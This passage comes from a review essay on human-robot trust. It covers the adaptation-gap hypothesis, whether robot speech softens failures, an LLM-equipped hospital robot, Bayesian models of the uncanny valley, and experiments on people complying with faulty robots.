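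The formula leaves out the robot's true capability, so a negative gap is not always bad. Suppose the owner of the invented home robot expects it to hand over her tea safely 75 times in 100, then lowers her estimate to 40 after several spills. Her adaptation gap is −35 points. If the true rate is 10 in 100, she still overestimates the robot by 30 points, but her trust is better calibrated than it was. She would be in more danger if she had lowered her estimate less. A researcher needs to know the true rate as well as the gap to tell whether a failure damaged trust or corrected it.

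### The coin game

Komatsu and Yamada tested their hypothesis on 20 Japanese university students, who played a video game about buried treasure. In each of 100 rounds, the game hid a coin in one of three hills at random. A robot beside the student suggested a hill by making one, two or three sounds, and the student could accept or ignore the suggestion. Ten students had an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which barked, and the other ten had a Lego MindStorms robot, which beeped. An experimenter in the next room controlled both robots and made 60% of their suggestions correct.

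Each coin was worth one point in the first 80 rounds and ten points after that, and the students could spend their points on stationery. Someone who followed every hint could expect 168 points, and someone who guessed at random could expect 93. So the robots were useful, even though they were wrong 40 times in 100.

Before and after the game, the students rated seven statements about the robot from 1 to 9, which gave an impression score of up to 63. Komatsu and Yamada also recorded expected and perceived function as percentages. They then grouped the students by whether their adaptation gap was positive or negative and left out the one student whose gap was zero.

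| Group | Function expected before | Function perceived after | Adaptation gap | Change in impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive gap (9 students) | 42.6% | 63.4% | +20.8 | about +4.9 points |
| Negative gap (10 students) | 68.7% | 51.0% | −17.7 | about −3.4 points |

Both changes in impression were statistically significant. Success in the game does not explain them, because the two groups scored similarly and high scorers did not like the robot significantly more than low scorers.

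The robot's appearance made no significant difference to expectations, impressions or scores, but with only ten students per robot, this is weak evidence that appearance doesn't matter. The average gap was −1.9 for the dog and +4.9 for the Lego robot, a difference of 6.8 points with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. In contrast, *Robot attractiveness and human emotional barriers* (2026) found that in public settings, errors by highly humanlike robots caused more disgust because they violated higher expectations. Neither robot in the coin game spoke, so the experiment did not test the effect of speech.

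### What the sorting could produce by itself

Komatsu and Yamada let the students play and then sorted them by whether their estimate of the robot had gone up or down, instead of assigning them a positive or negative gap beforehand. This guarantees that one group's average will rise and the other's will fall, even if nobody has learned anything. If each student had written down two random numbers instead, most students with a low first number would land in the positive group and most with a high one in the negative group, and the two averages would swap places, as they did in the experiment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Across all the students the average gap was close to zero, so the robots neither pleased nor disappointed them as a whole.

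The students probably did learn something. The two groups' averages were 26 points apart before the game and only 12 points apart afterwards, whereas random numbers would have left them as far apart after the swap as before it. If the percentages are estimates of how often the hints were right, the pleased group finished about 3 points above the true rate, while the disappointed group went from about 9 points above it to 9 points below.

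The change in impressions is more interesting because the sorting does not guarantee it, but a passing mood could still produce it. A student who felt generous at the start would have rated both the robot's function and its appeal highly, then given lower scores for both ten minutes later. Komatsu and Yamada adjusted for the students' starting impressions and still found a significant difference between the groups. That makes it unlikely that impressions simply drifted back towards the average, but the adjustment cannot remove the effect of a mood on both sets of answers. Impressions might also have influenced ratings of the robot's function, with students who got tired of the beeping judging the hints more harshly.

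The paper also describes its measures confusingly. The students presumably estimated the robot's function in a separate question, but the paper doesn't include that question. It reads as if they rated the same seven statements for both function and impression, which would make the finding circular. The results rule this out, because the positive group's function score rose by 20.8 percentage points while its impression score rose by less than a tenth of its maximum. The two measures still overlap, because the seven statements include "I have a high level of confidence in this agent" and "I can leave the important tasks to this agent". Anyone who concludes that the hints are poor should agree less with both, even without feeling disappointed.

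The study did not test the prediction that disappointed people stop interacting, because every game lasted 100 rounds. It also did not test the prediction about a gap of zero, which applied to only one student. *Effects of Adaptation Gap on Users' Variation of Impression about Artificial Agents* (Komatsu and Yamada, 2009) reported the same finding earlier in an almost identical abstract. Both papers may describe one experiment, so the earlier one does not clearly add a second confirmation.

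### Other tests of the idea

Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by varying what the robot does. In *Influences of Appearance and Movement of Real-Time Responding Anthropomorphic Agents*, Hagiwara, Tawatsuji and Matsui varied how accurately and how fast humanlike agents responded to instructions. People again had worse impressions when an agent fell short of their expectations. However, they might dislike an inaccurate agent regardless of what they had expected.

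A cleaner method is to vary the expectation and keep the failure the same. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) does this in two online studies with 600 people. Participants first watch a video that leads them to expect much or little of a robot, and then the robot fails. The robot is either Pepper, a humanoid, or Furhat, a talking robot head. The studies mainly test whether explaining the failure helps, but the same method would suit a test of fluent speech, with a conversation in place of the first video.

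The size of the gap should matter as well as its direction. Komatsu and Yamada put a student whose estimate fell by one point in the same group as one whose estimate fell by 40. *From Failing to Exceeding User Expectations* (Hu, Crisp and colleagues, 2026) examines how both size and direction relate to people's intention to adopt a robot. Studying size could show whether people overlook small disappointments, and whether a robot gains as much from a pleasant surprise as it loses from an unpleasant one. But someone who intends to adopt a robot may stop using it after a month of repeated mistakes.

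Some evidence does not fit the hypothesis. In *ロボットとの対話における被験者の事前の認識・対話特徴・対話後の評価の関係*, 小松, 中村 and colleagues analysed conversations with robots exhibited at the Osaka Expo. People who thought well of the robots beforehand still rated them highly afterwards, however active they were in the conversation. Among people who thought poorly of the robots beforehand, the active ones gave significantly lower ratings afterwards. If low expectations protected a robot from disappointing people, those who thought poorly of the robots should have been easy to please. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because people can think well of robots without expecting them to be very capable, but it suggests that people can keep a favourable view after talking to a real robot.

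Whether users want to talk to a robot again may also depend more on the quality of the conversation than on changes in their opinion of the robot. In *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), students talked one-to-one with a humanoid robot and rated how pleasant, creepy and approachable it was before and after. Their ratings changed, but the changes did not significantly predict whether they wanted to talk to it again. How interesting and natural they found the conversation predicted this much better. The owner of a home robot with a good language model might therefore keep talking to it for a long time, even if its arm kept failing. This is an inference, because the students' robot had no physical job.

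In a Japanese article, *HAIヒューマンエージェントインタラクション* (山田, 2021), Yamada uses the hypothesis to recommend that a robot meant to keep its users should look less able than it is. He gives the example of an android that looks exactly like a person, which was a bad design because no machine at the time could converse like one. Language models have weakened that reason, but by the same rule, a voice that makes the arm seem better than it is would now be a bad design. Yamada also describes a 2012 follow-up, again with an AIBO and a Lego robot, in which differences in the gap significantly affected whether people kept interacting. He attributes these differences to the robots' looks, although looks had no detectable effect in the coin game.

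Low expectations are not enough to make a robot satisfying. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) calls a match between expectations and capabilities a precondition for a good interaction, but adds that the interaction may still be poor if the robot can do very little. An owner who correctly expects her robot to spill the tea in nine of ten attempts will not be disappointed, but she will still have to carry the tea herself.

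### Can speech soften a failure?

Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022), in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, found signs that robots lose less trust from their mistakes if they talk, although the adaptation gap suggests they should lose more. They recruited 227 people online and showed them videos of Epi, a humanoid robot with a movable head. When someone presented an object, the robot turned its head either towards the object or in a random direction. The participants completed a trust questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 100, first after seeing a still picture of the robot and again after the video.

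In the first experiment, with 110 people, the robot then played a recording of a computerised voice giving facts about the object. Changes in trust did not differ significantly between people who saw it look the right way and people who saw it look the wrong way (p = 0.179). In the second experiment, 117 other people saw a silent version, and the difference was significant (p < 0.05), apparently because people trusted the robot less after it looked the wrong way. Krantz and colleagues conclude that the ability to speak almost completely prevented this loss of trust, perhaps by making the robot seem more intelligent.

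The experiments cannot establish this. One significant result and one non-significant result may differ only by chance, and the researchers never compared speech with silence in the same experiment. The two groups' average ages also differed by 12 years.

The cover stories are a bigger problem. The first group heard that the robot would answer children's questions in a classroom and that the study was comparing voices, which gave them a reason to ignore where it looked. The second group heard that the robot was reporting the objects it saw to an unseen operator, a job in which looking the wrong way is a serious fault. What the robot said may have mattered too. The talking robot turned away from an object and then gave facts about it, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that it had seen the object after all.

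Other ratings suggest that speech raised opinions of the robot generally but did little to reduce the effect of the mistake. The talking robot's average score for intelligence was 4.14 when it looked the right way and 3.93 when it looked the wrong way. The silent robot's scores were 3.31 and 3.04, so the talking robot scored higher with the mistake than the silent one did without it. The mistake lowered the score by about 0.2 points with speech and 0.3 without, while the talking robot scored more than 0.8 points higher than the silent one in both cases.

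In the kitchen videos of Cha and colleagues, dropping a meal tended to hurt people's view of a robot's physical capability more if the robot had been making small talk. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because neither study gives firm evidence about whether speech changes the effect of a failure, and they measured different things. Cha and colleagues asked about physical capability after a failure that left food on the floor, while Krantz and colleagues asked about trust after a robot turned its head the wrong way, with no visible consequences.

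The type of speech also differed. Remarks about basketball don't help a robot serve a meal, but providing facts about an object is part of a classroom robot's job. The quiz robot in Ali and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since its whole job was to talk and good grammar improved its ratings most when its answers were wrong. Speech may soften the effect of a failure when it shows a skill the job requires, but help little or even do harm when the job is physical. If so, a language model would do more to offset the mistakes of a robot receptionist than those of a robot that carries hot drinks.

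To test this, researchers would need to have the same robot make the same physical mistake, and vary whether it is silent, makes small talk or talks knowledgeably about the task. They would also need to repeat the comparison with more and less serious mistakes, because *Polite or playful* (2026) found that the most effective style of apology depends on how serious the mistake is.

Even if speech does soften the effect of failures on trust, that may not be good for the user. Krantz and colleagues treat loss of trust as something to reduce, which makes sense for a capable robot that makes a rare mistake. But when a robot spills nine hot drinks in ten, its owner ought to lose trust in it quickly. If a pleasant voice kept her trust steady through the first few spills, she would overtrust the robot for longer.

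### Errors in a geriatric hospital

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot's failures with patients who had practical questions at a geriatric day hospital in Paris in 2023. The robot, ARI, is a 1.65-metre humanoid on wheels with movable arms and a touchscreen. Patients could ask it for directions, help with appointments or entertainment. Ten patients used a version with an older dialogue system, and 18 others later used one with Vicuna-13B, a small language model by today's standards.

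The robot gave a relevant and coherent answer in 74.5% of 94 exchanges with the language model, compared with 25% of 36 without it. The patients also found the robot more acceptable, scoring it 20.8 out of 30 on average instead of 12.8. That is still below the 25.8 that counts as high acceptability.

| Type of error | Older dialogue system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to understand | 47.2% | 17.0% |
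| Gave an inappropriate answer | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Broke off before finishing | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical fault | 11.1% | 11.7% |

In about one exchange in seven, the version with the language model stopped partway through a reply, which the older version never did. For instance, it told a patient that the toilets were on the left as you come out, but stopped before saying out of where. A patient may set off after hearing half of a confident direction, when a reply of "I don't understand" would have made it clear that she had to ask somebody else.

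Observers scored patients' engagement by how much they talked, moved and showed emotion, and none of these scores differed significantly between the version that gave better answers and the other version. Patients who talked more tended to find the robot less acceptable. Blavette and colleagues suggest that some of them talked more because they had to repair misunderstandings. Designers could therefore be wrong to treat long conversations as a sign of trust, since the robot's failures may also make conversations longer.

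The improvement may not be entirely due to the language model. The two versions met different patients, who may have asked different kinds of questions. The engineers had also improved the robot's vision software and its on-screen transcript. The 130 exchanges came from only 28 people, so they are less informative than exchanges with 130 different people would be. The patients who met the newer version scored somewhat lower on a test of cognitive function, which if anything should have made the robot's task harder.

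The results may also leave out some of the worst sessions. Blavette and colleagues recruited 41 people and analysed 28. They excluded the other 13, who had refused to engage with the robot, withdrawn consent for filming or had equipment malfunction during their session. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* calls on researchers to report more of what studies like these leave out. If researchers routinely exclude sessions in which a robot breaks down or a person walks away, the published evidence will understate how badly failure affects trust.

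Some patients blamed the robot when it failed, and one asked, "Doesn't it understand anything?" Others wondered whether they were speaking loudly enough or whether a surgical mask was the problem, and one mentioned trouble with their own ears. A patient who blames her own hearing has no reason to think less of the robot, so a failure that should correct her expectations leaves them unchanged. The transcript on the robot's screen helped at least one patient see the problem. The patient pointed out that the robot had understood the question, since the words were on the screen, but still had not answered it.

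People find it harder to blame themselves when a robot spills a drink than when it mishears a question, although an owner might still think she had reached for the mug too early. ARI did no physical work for these patients. Blavette and colleagues also did not record the patients' expectations beforehand, so nobody can calculate their adaptation gaps.

### Do expectations correct themselves?

The students in the coin game had almost ideal conditions for learning. They saw 100 hints in about ten minutes and could check each one soon after seeing it, and the robot's accuracy never changed. Even so, the two groups' average estimates of its function were 12 points apart at the end. The owner of a home robot might ask for tea only once a day, and a software update could change the robot's success rate before she has seen enough attempts to judge the old rate.

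Longer studies suggest that first expectations persist. *The Impact of Social Expectation towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, a doctoral thesis, measured what social role people expected a robot to play, then followed their repeated interactions with robots over two months in one study and twice a week for six weeks in another. In both, people's initial expectations affected how they evaluated the interactions throughout. These expectations were about how a robot would behave socially. People may more readily revise a belief about how often a robot drops things, because they can see each drop.

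Blavette and colleagues cite similar research on speech, which found that older adults tend to approach talking machines with the norms of human conversation, and that these expectations can persist even after repeated exposure. Some of the hospital patients kept treating the robot as a human conversation partner after several errors in a row. In long studies, researchers have apparently not yet asked owners of robots with language models each week how many times in 100 they expect a physical task to succeed.

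A simple model shows how slowly an owner could correct her belief about a robot's physical abilities. Suppose her initial estimate of 75% for the tea counts as much as ten attempts she had seen herself. If she then sees ten attempts and only one succeeds, her estimate becomes (7.5 + 1) / 20, or about 43%. After 50 attempts with five successes, it is still about 21%, twice the true rate of 10%. Real people may learn faster than this, particularly if a failure scalds them.

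Few owners would sit through 50 attempts. If the owner gives up after two spills, her estimate stays at 7.5 / 12, or about 63%, because she sees no more attempts that could lower it. She may also decide that the whole arm is unreliable and stop asking the robot to fetch cups, which it does well. She no longer risks a tea spill herself, but if a guest asks whether the robot can bring a hot drink, she may well say that it usually can.

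## Does the uncanny valley explain reactions to mismatched robots?

The uncanny valley may explain why some robots make people uneasy, but it doesn't explain why people overestimate what a robot's arm can do. A robot can cause this mistaken belief without the feeling of unease, or the reverse, and most experiments on the uncanny valley measured only the feeling. Making a robot less eerie could even make people overestimate it more, because people find a more humanlike voice more pleasant but also imagine a more humanlike body when they hear it.

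### Mori's hypothesis and its two readings

In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a Japanese robotics professor, proposed that people feel more affinity for a robot the more human it looks, until it looks almost human, when affinity drops sharply and they find it eerie. Affinity recovers once they can no longer tell the robot from a healthy person. Mori drew this as a curve with a valley in it, and *Creepy cats and strange high houses* notes that he made the valley steeper for things that move.

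Researchers have read the hypothesis in two ways. The likeness reading is that being nearly human causes the unease, perhaps because viewers can't decide whether they are looking at a person or a machine. The mismatch reading is that conflicting cues cause it, such as a human voice from a mechanical face. The invented home robot has wheels and a two-fingered gripper, so nobody would take it for a person. The likeness reading therefore gives no reason to find it eerie, but the mismatch reading does, because the robot sounds human and looks like a machine.

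The evidence for the uncanny valley is mixed. According to *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, more than two-thirds of studies have found the effect. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) describes the evidence as inconsistent, but finds more support for mismatch as an explanation than for difficulty in telling humans from machines.

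An artificial face could cause unease because it is nearly human or because some of its features are more realistic than others, and these two explanations are hard to separate. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman (2016), in *Familiar faces rendered strange*, point out that some facial features are harder to make realistic than others. Any artificial face that people can still tell from a real one is therefore likely to be both nearly human and inconsistent, so an experiment that only makes faces more realistic cannot show which of the two caused the unease.

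### Faces with the wrong eyes

Chattopadhyay and MacDorman varied consistency separately from realism. They photographed six people, two animals and four objects, made a computer model of each, and blended the photograph and model in steps. In the consistent images, every part was equally realistic. In the inconsistent ones, a face might have computer-made eyes and mouth in photographed skin, or the reverse. They could then compare a face that was half real throughout with one that had artificial eyes and mouth but completely real skin.

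In the study, 365 students rated eeriness by choosing between opposites such as "ordinary" and "creepy". The researchers made ten comparisons each for human faces, animal faces and objects. Inconsistency made human faces significantly eerier in six comparisons and animal faces in seven, but it made no significant difference for the objects. The effects were small, and the largest for animals was just under half a standard deviation.

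The result for objects matters most for home robots. Mismatched parts did not make a camera or a washing machine eerie, so mismatch may disturb people only in things that resemble living creatures. A robot with an arm and a pleasant voice is somewhere between a washing machine and a person, and still images can't show whether people would react to it as an object or as a living creature.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, had 548 participants and found that greater uncertainty about what a thing was did not increase the effect. The two papers share images and some of the ratings, so they are not independent confirmations.

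Experiments that combine faces with voices are closer to the case of a talking robot. Mitchell and colleagues (2011) compared a robot and a human, each with either a human or a synthetic voice. People found the mismatched pairs eerier than the matched ones. Higgins, Zibrek and colleagues (2022) warn that altering a voice can introduce artefacts that make it sound unnatural, which might explain why a person with an altered voice seems eerie. It would not explain why the robot seemed eerier with a natural human voice than with a synthetic one.

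### Roger Moore's model

In 2012 Roger Moore, who studies speech technology at the University of Sheffield, proposed a mathematical model of how conflicting cues could produce the uncanny valley. *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Ueyama, 2015) sets out the model's equations with the numbers needed to work through an example.

A person judges how human something is from several cues, such as its face and its movements. Each cue S has a value from 0 (completely machine-like) to 1 (fully human), and some cues are more reliable than others. The person does not simply accept the value. She works out how likely it is that the cue comes from a human or from something else, and her perception shifts towards what is typical of the likelier category. The size of the shift is

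D(S) = E(H | S) − S

where E(H | S) is the human-likeness she expects after taking the categories into account. A precise cue leaves little room for a shift. A vague one leaves more, especially near the boundary between the categories.

Moore defines perceptual tension, V, as the variance of these shifts across the cues:

V = E[D²] − (E[D])²

If all the cues shift her perception by the same amount, the tension is zero. Her affinity for the thing is then

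F(S) = p(S) − kV(S)

where p(S) reflects how often she meets such things and k is her sensitivity to conflict between cues.

Ueyama's version has a narrow category for humans (mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.05) and a broad one for everything else (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5), and treats the two as equally likely in advance. One cue is vague, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and the other is precise, with an uncertainty of 0.05. Ueyama sets k at 150 and averages the affinity over both cues. The table applies these numbers to three robots, each with the same value for both cues.

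| | Machine-like (0.4) | Almost human (0.7) | Fully human (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is human, from the vague cue | 4% | 49% | 80% |
| Chance that it is human, from the precise cue | almost 0% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Shift from the vague cue | +0.034 | +0.125 | −0.014 |
| Shift from the precise cue | +0.001 | −0.002 | almost 0 |
| Average p(S) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 2.14 |
| Tension multiplied by 150 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
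| Affinity | 0.34 | −0.08 | 2.13 |

(The values of p(S) are probability densities, so they can be greater than 1.)

The robot in the middle column is in the valley. It is about as likely to be human as not according to the vague cue, which pulls her perception an eighth of the scale towards human. But it is almost certainly not human according to the precise cue, which hardly moves her perception. The difference between the two shifts creates enough tension to push affinity below zero. If both cues were equally vague, they would shift her perception equally, the tension would disappear and affinity would be 0.68. In this model, people can therefore be unsure what something is without finding it eerie, as long as all the cues leave them equally unsure.

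The equation failed when Chattopadhyay and MacDorman first tried it on real ratings, partly because it does not account for how humanlike a thing is, so it treats a mismatched camera like a mismatched face. They replaced p(S) with participants' own ratings of how familiar each image looked. The revised equation then closely matched the shape of the eeriness curve for human faces. But some of that match may come from how the questions were worded. Participants rated familiarity on scales such as "rarely seen" to "common" and eeriness on scales such as "ordinary" to "creepy". Someone who thought a face looked odd would probably have given it a poor score on both.

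### A human voice in an obvious machine

Moore's equation predicts almost no unease when an obviously mechanical body has an obviously human voice, even though people found such a combination eerier in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the home robot's voice has a value of 1.0 and its body a value of 0.4, and both cues are precise. Neither value is near the boundary between the categories, so neither cue shifts the owner's perception by more than about 0.001. The tension is less than a thousandth of that in the middle column of the table.

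A newer model makes the opposite prediction. *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa, 2026) defines affinity by how well a person's expectations of robots, or of humans, account for what that person perceives. Its formula includes the squared difference between how human a robot looks and how human its movements are, so a large mismatch lowers affinity wherever the category boundary lies.

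The paper's example uses a scale where a typical robot is 0 and a typical human is 10. With these settings, the formula gives an affinity of −3.7 for something that looks and moves like a robot and −2.9 for something that looks and moves like a human. Among things whose looks and movements match, the lowest affinity is about −5.8, roughly two-thirds of the way from robot to human. For something that looks like a robot but moves like a human, affinity is −17.4. If the same formula holds for voices, the home robot should be far eerier than any android whose voice and looks match.

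Honda and colleagues have tested only the part of the model that concerns appearance. They showed 33 adults still pictures that blended a robot's face into a man's, and familiarity dipped for the faces in between. Blurring the pictures made the dip shallower, which suggests that people need to see fine detail to be put off. The pictures had no sound or movement, so the only evidence for the mismatch penalty comes from simulation. The researchers also recruited only people without strong psychological resistance to humanoid robots, which probably excluded some of the people most likely to feel uneasy.

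Neither model gives a reliable prediction for a home robot with a language model. Moore's model was designed to explain eeriness near the boundary between human and nonhuman, and there is no evidence yet for the most relevant term in Honda and colleagues' model. An experiment could decide between them by giving a plainly mechanical robot either a human or a synthetic voice and asking people how eerie it seems.

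### The habitability gap

Mismatch can also make a machine hard to use. *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (Moore, 2016) discusses the habitability gap, a drop in usability that can occur when a spoken interface becomes more flexible without becoming fully capable. A system that accepts ten fixed commands is limited, but its users can learn all ten. Accepting freer speech makes the system easier to use at first, but usability falls sharply once people no longer know what they can say.

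Moore offers this as one reason so few people regularly used the voice assistants of the time. In a survey he cites, 13% of respondents used an assistant such as Siri every day, while 46% had tried one once and given up.

Moore observes that the curve has almost exactly the same shape as Mori's. He argues from his own model that designers can avoid both drops by making a machine's looks, voice and behaviour consistent. A natural human voice confuses users if the software behind it understands much less than a human would. He concludes that designers should match the whole system to its least capable component, so he recommends robotic voices for robots.

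Mori's curve has the same shape as the habitability curve, but it shows how people feel about a machine rather than how well they can use it. Someone can be comfortable with a voice assistant without knowing which requests it can handle. The people in the survey who gave up mainly blamed inaccuracy and a lack of privacy, neither of which is eeriness. The habitability gap arises because users don't know a system's limits, so it has more in common with overestimating a robot than with finding it creepy.

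### Have language models closed it?

Moore suspected that the problem might be permanent. People understand each other partly by modelling each other's minds, which they can do because they have similar bodies and experiences. A machine doesn't share those bodies and experiences, so he suggested that a general-purpose talking machine might be impossible in principle, and compared trying to build one to trying to build a vehicle that travels faster than light.

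This has proved too pessimistic about conversation, because people can now phrase a question to a language model however they like and usually get a sensible answer. They seldom need to wonder what they are allowed to say. Even the small model in Blavette and colleagues' hospital robot did much better than the older dialogue system.

For the robot as a whole, the gap has probably moved from what people can say to what they can ask it to do. Users of old voice interfaces discovered the limits early, because the system failed to understand their requests. The home robot understands "hand me my tea" and agrees to do it, so its owner discovers the limit only when the mug tips over. She faces the same uncertainty Moore describes, but a mistake now has worse consequences than having to repeat a sentence.

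This is an inference from how such robots work, and it would be easy to test. Researchers could give the same robot either a short list of fixed commands or a language model, and count how often people ask it for things it cannot do. They could also check whether people still make such requests after a week, since people should take longer to learn the limits of a robot that accepts any sentence.

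Moore's rule about the least capable component is hard to apply to a robot with an arm. The home robot is good at fetching cups but bad at handing over hot tea. If its voice and manner were modest enough to match its skill at handing over tea, its owner might never ask it to fetch a cup. The rule works best when one weakness affects everything a machine does, as poor speech recognition does in a voice assistant.

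Moore himself mentions that people and dogs work well together despite a mismatch, since people talk to dogs although dogs understand very little language. Owners do not expect a dog to follow a conversation, and they adapt how they speak to it. A person talking to a fluent robot has much less reason to adapt, because the robot answers ordinary sentences.

### Does a good conversation make an android less creepy?

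Nadine is a robot that looks very much like a real woman and can move its face and upper body. Kang, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Uncanny Valley Effect in Hyper-Realistic Robots*, placed it in a lobby at the University of Geneva and had it converse using GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Students rated the robot, talked to it about anything they liked for an average of six minutes, and then rated it again.

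| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creepy | 3.46 | 2.91 |
| Pleasant | 2.90 | 3.71 |
| Approachable | 3.22 | 3.85 |

All three changes were statistically significant. Creepiness fell the least, by 0.39 standard deviations, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some students still felt uncomfortable. The creepiness ratings also varied more afterwards, with the standard deviation rising from 0.95 to 1.21, so the conversation did not reassure everyone equally.

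The paper gives the number of participants as 80 in the abstract, 58 in the introduction and 68 in the description of the method. If students gave whole-number ratings, all six averages are possible with 68 participants but not with 80 or 58. The paper's regression analysis also implies 68.

The bigger weakness is that everyone had the same conversation partner, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the language model contributed. The students may have just got used to a strange face. Honda and colleagues cite earlier studies in which repeated exposure made robots less uncanny, and six minutes with Nadine might have a similar effect. The students also answered the same questions twice within a few minutes, so some may have guessed that the researchers hoped for an improvement.

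An earlier version of Nadine used A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot that matches what people say to patterns and replies from templates. Researchers could have some students talk to Nadine with that chatbot, others talk to it with the language model, and a third group sit opposite it in silence. If creepiness fell equally in all three groups, exposure would explain the drop. If it fell most with the language model, good conversation would explain part of the drop.

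The study also cannot show that Nadine moved out of an uncanny valley. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, describe a strict standard that requires researchers to compare at least five levels of human-likeness, because a robot may be creepy for reasons unrelated to being almost human. Kang and colleagues tested only one robot, so their result concerns its creepiness and not the shape of Mori's curve.

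Even if conversation did make Nadine less creepy, it might not do the same for the home robot. Talking like a human fits Nadine's human appearance but not the home robot's machine-like one. If unease comes from mismatched cues, a better language model could make people less uneasy about an android and more uneasy about a wheeled robot with a gripper.

### Eeriness and overestimation

Kang and colleagues did not ask the students what they thought Nadine could do, so the ratings don't show whether students overestimated its abilities. A student might have found Nadine charming and wrongly believed it could fetch a coffee, while someone who found it creepy might have judged its abilities correctly.

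The other experiments on faces also bear on how mismatched things make people feel, because Chattopadhyay and MacDorman measured eeriness and Honda and colleagues measured familiarity. Cha and colleagues' kitchen videos bear on what people believe about a robot, because participants rated what it could physically do. The adaptation gap is also about belief. None of these studies shows whether people overestimate the robots they find eerie.

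Research on voices comes closer, because it recorded both how eerie people found a robot's voice and what body they imagined for it. In *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, people found more realistic robot voices more pleasant and less eerie. They also more often gave the robot a real human name and imagined a more human-looking body. *The Human Takes It All* also found that humanlike synthetic voices were less eerie and more likable. A manufacturer that chooses a natural voice to put people at ease may therefore lead them to picture a body that the robot doesn't have. However, imagining a humanlike body is different from estimating how often its hands would succeed, and owners who can see the robot's gripper don't have to imagine as much of its body.

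A more humanlike face can also lead people to attribute more mind to a robot. *Robots with Display Screens* reports this effect in an experiment where 30 people used the same robot with three different face displays. The experiment measured eeriness separately, which is the right way to distinguish the feeling from beliefs about the robot's mind.

People may reveal such beliefs in how they speak. *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* compared conversations with two robots at a conference. People used more complex sentences with ERICA, the more humanlike robot, than with TELECO. The paper suggests they assumed ERICA could follow more complicated language. If so, researchers could detect an inflated belief without a questionnaire, although people may also speak more formally to something that looks like a person.

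These beliefs concern the robot's mind more than its physical abilities. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) mentions the perceptual belief problem, Thellman and Ziemke's term for the mismatch between what a robot can perceive and understand and what people think it can. Researchers need to measure a similar mismatch about physical skill separately. A user may doubt a home robot's grip even if she thinks it understands her perfectly. Another may think the robot is stupid but trust it with a hot mug because she has seen it carry a cup.

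### Can eeriness protect people from overtrust?

If people trust eerie robots less, their unease might offset some of the overestimation. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, 41 of which tested the connection. Seventeen reported a direct effect on trust or a related outcome such as perceived competence, 24 reported an effect that was indirect or depended on the circumstances, and ten reported none. These counts add up to more than 41 because ten studies belong to both of the first two groups. Alipour and colleagues accepted each study's claim to have found an uncanny valley, so some of the effects may have other causes.

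In an experiment that produced one of the clearest results, Mathur and Reichling showed people pictures of robot faces and asked how much they would entrust to each one, up to 100 virtual dollars. People entrusted less to the faces that fell into the uncanny valley. But entrusting virtual money to a picture is very different from reaching for a mug that a robot is holding. None of the 53 studies measured trust itself by how people behaved in a real encounter with a robot or other agent.

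Other work in the review suggests that feelings about a machine may have little influence on reliance. Kulms and Kopp found that people tended to report more trust in an agent that looked more human, but whether they actually trusted its advice during a task depended mainly on how good the advice was. People might depend more on appearances when they judge a robot's arm, because its grip is harder to check than advice.

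Even if eeriness does reduce trust, it would work like general scepticism, making an owner equally wary of what the robot says about tea and of its ability to carry a cup. She might also get used to the robot within weeks and lose her caution, even though its arm spilled drinks as often as before.

Some people may not have this protection. Tu and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, had 255 people rate pictures of robot faces. Trust dipped for the almost-human faces among younger and middle-aged adults, but participants aged 60 to 87 trusted faces more the more human they looked. If the same holds for real robots, a manufacturer cannot count on unease to make older customers cautious. Older people are also among those most likely to need a robot that carries things.

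## Do people act on an inflated view of a robot?

People often do what a robot tells them, even after watching it make mistakes. But the best-known experiments measured whether people obeyed a robot's requests or followed its directions, not whether they relied on its arm to do a physical task. The researchers also didn't vary how fluently the robot spoke, so the results don't prove that fluent speech causes overreliance.

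### Orange juice in the plant

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested whether people stop cooperating with a robot that makes mistakes. They invited 40 people, aged 19 to 60, to a house where each was supposedly meeting a friend to make lunch. The friend was out, so the visitor dealt with the friend's robot instead. The robot carried out some visitors' selections correctly and drove smoothly, while for others it got a selection wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

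The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in to the friend's account with a password the robot supplied.

Visitors who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they were not significantly less likely to do what it asked. Most people in both groups went along with the requests. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 poured the juice. The type of request made a significant difference, because people were less willing to do things they couldn't undo.

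The faults may still have had some effect on behaviour. If each group had 20 people, the difference in the share who poured the juice would have had to be about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller difference.

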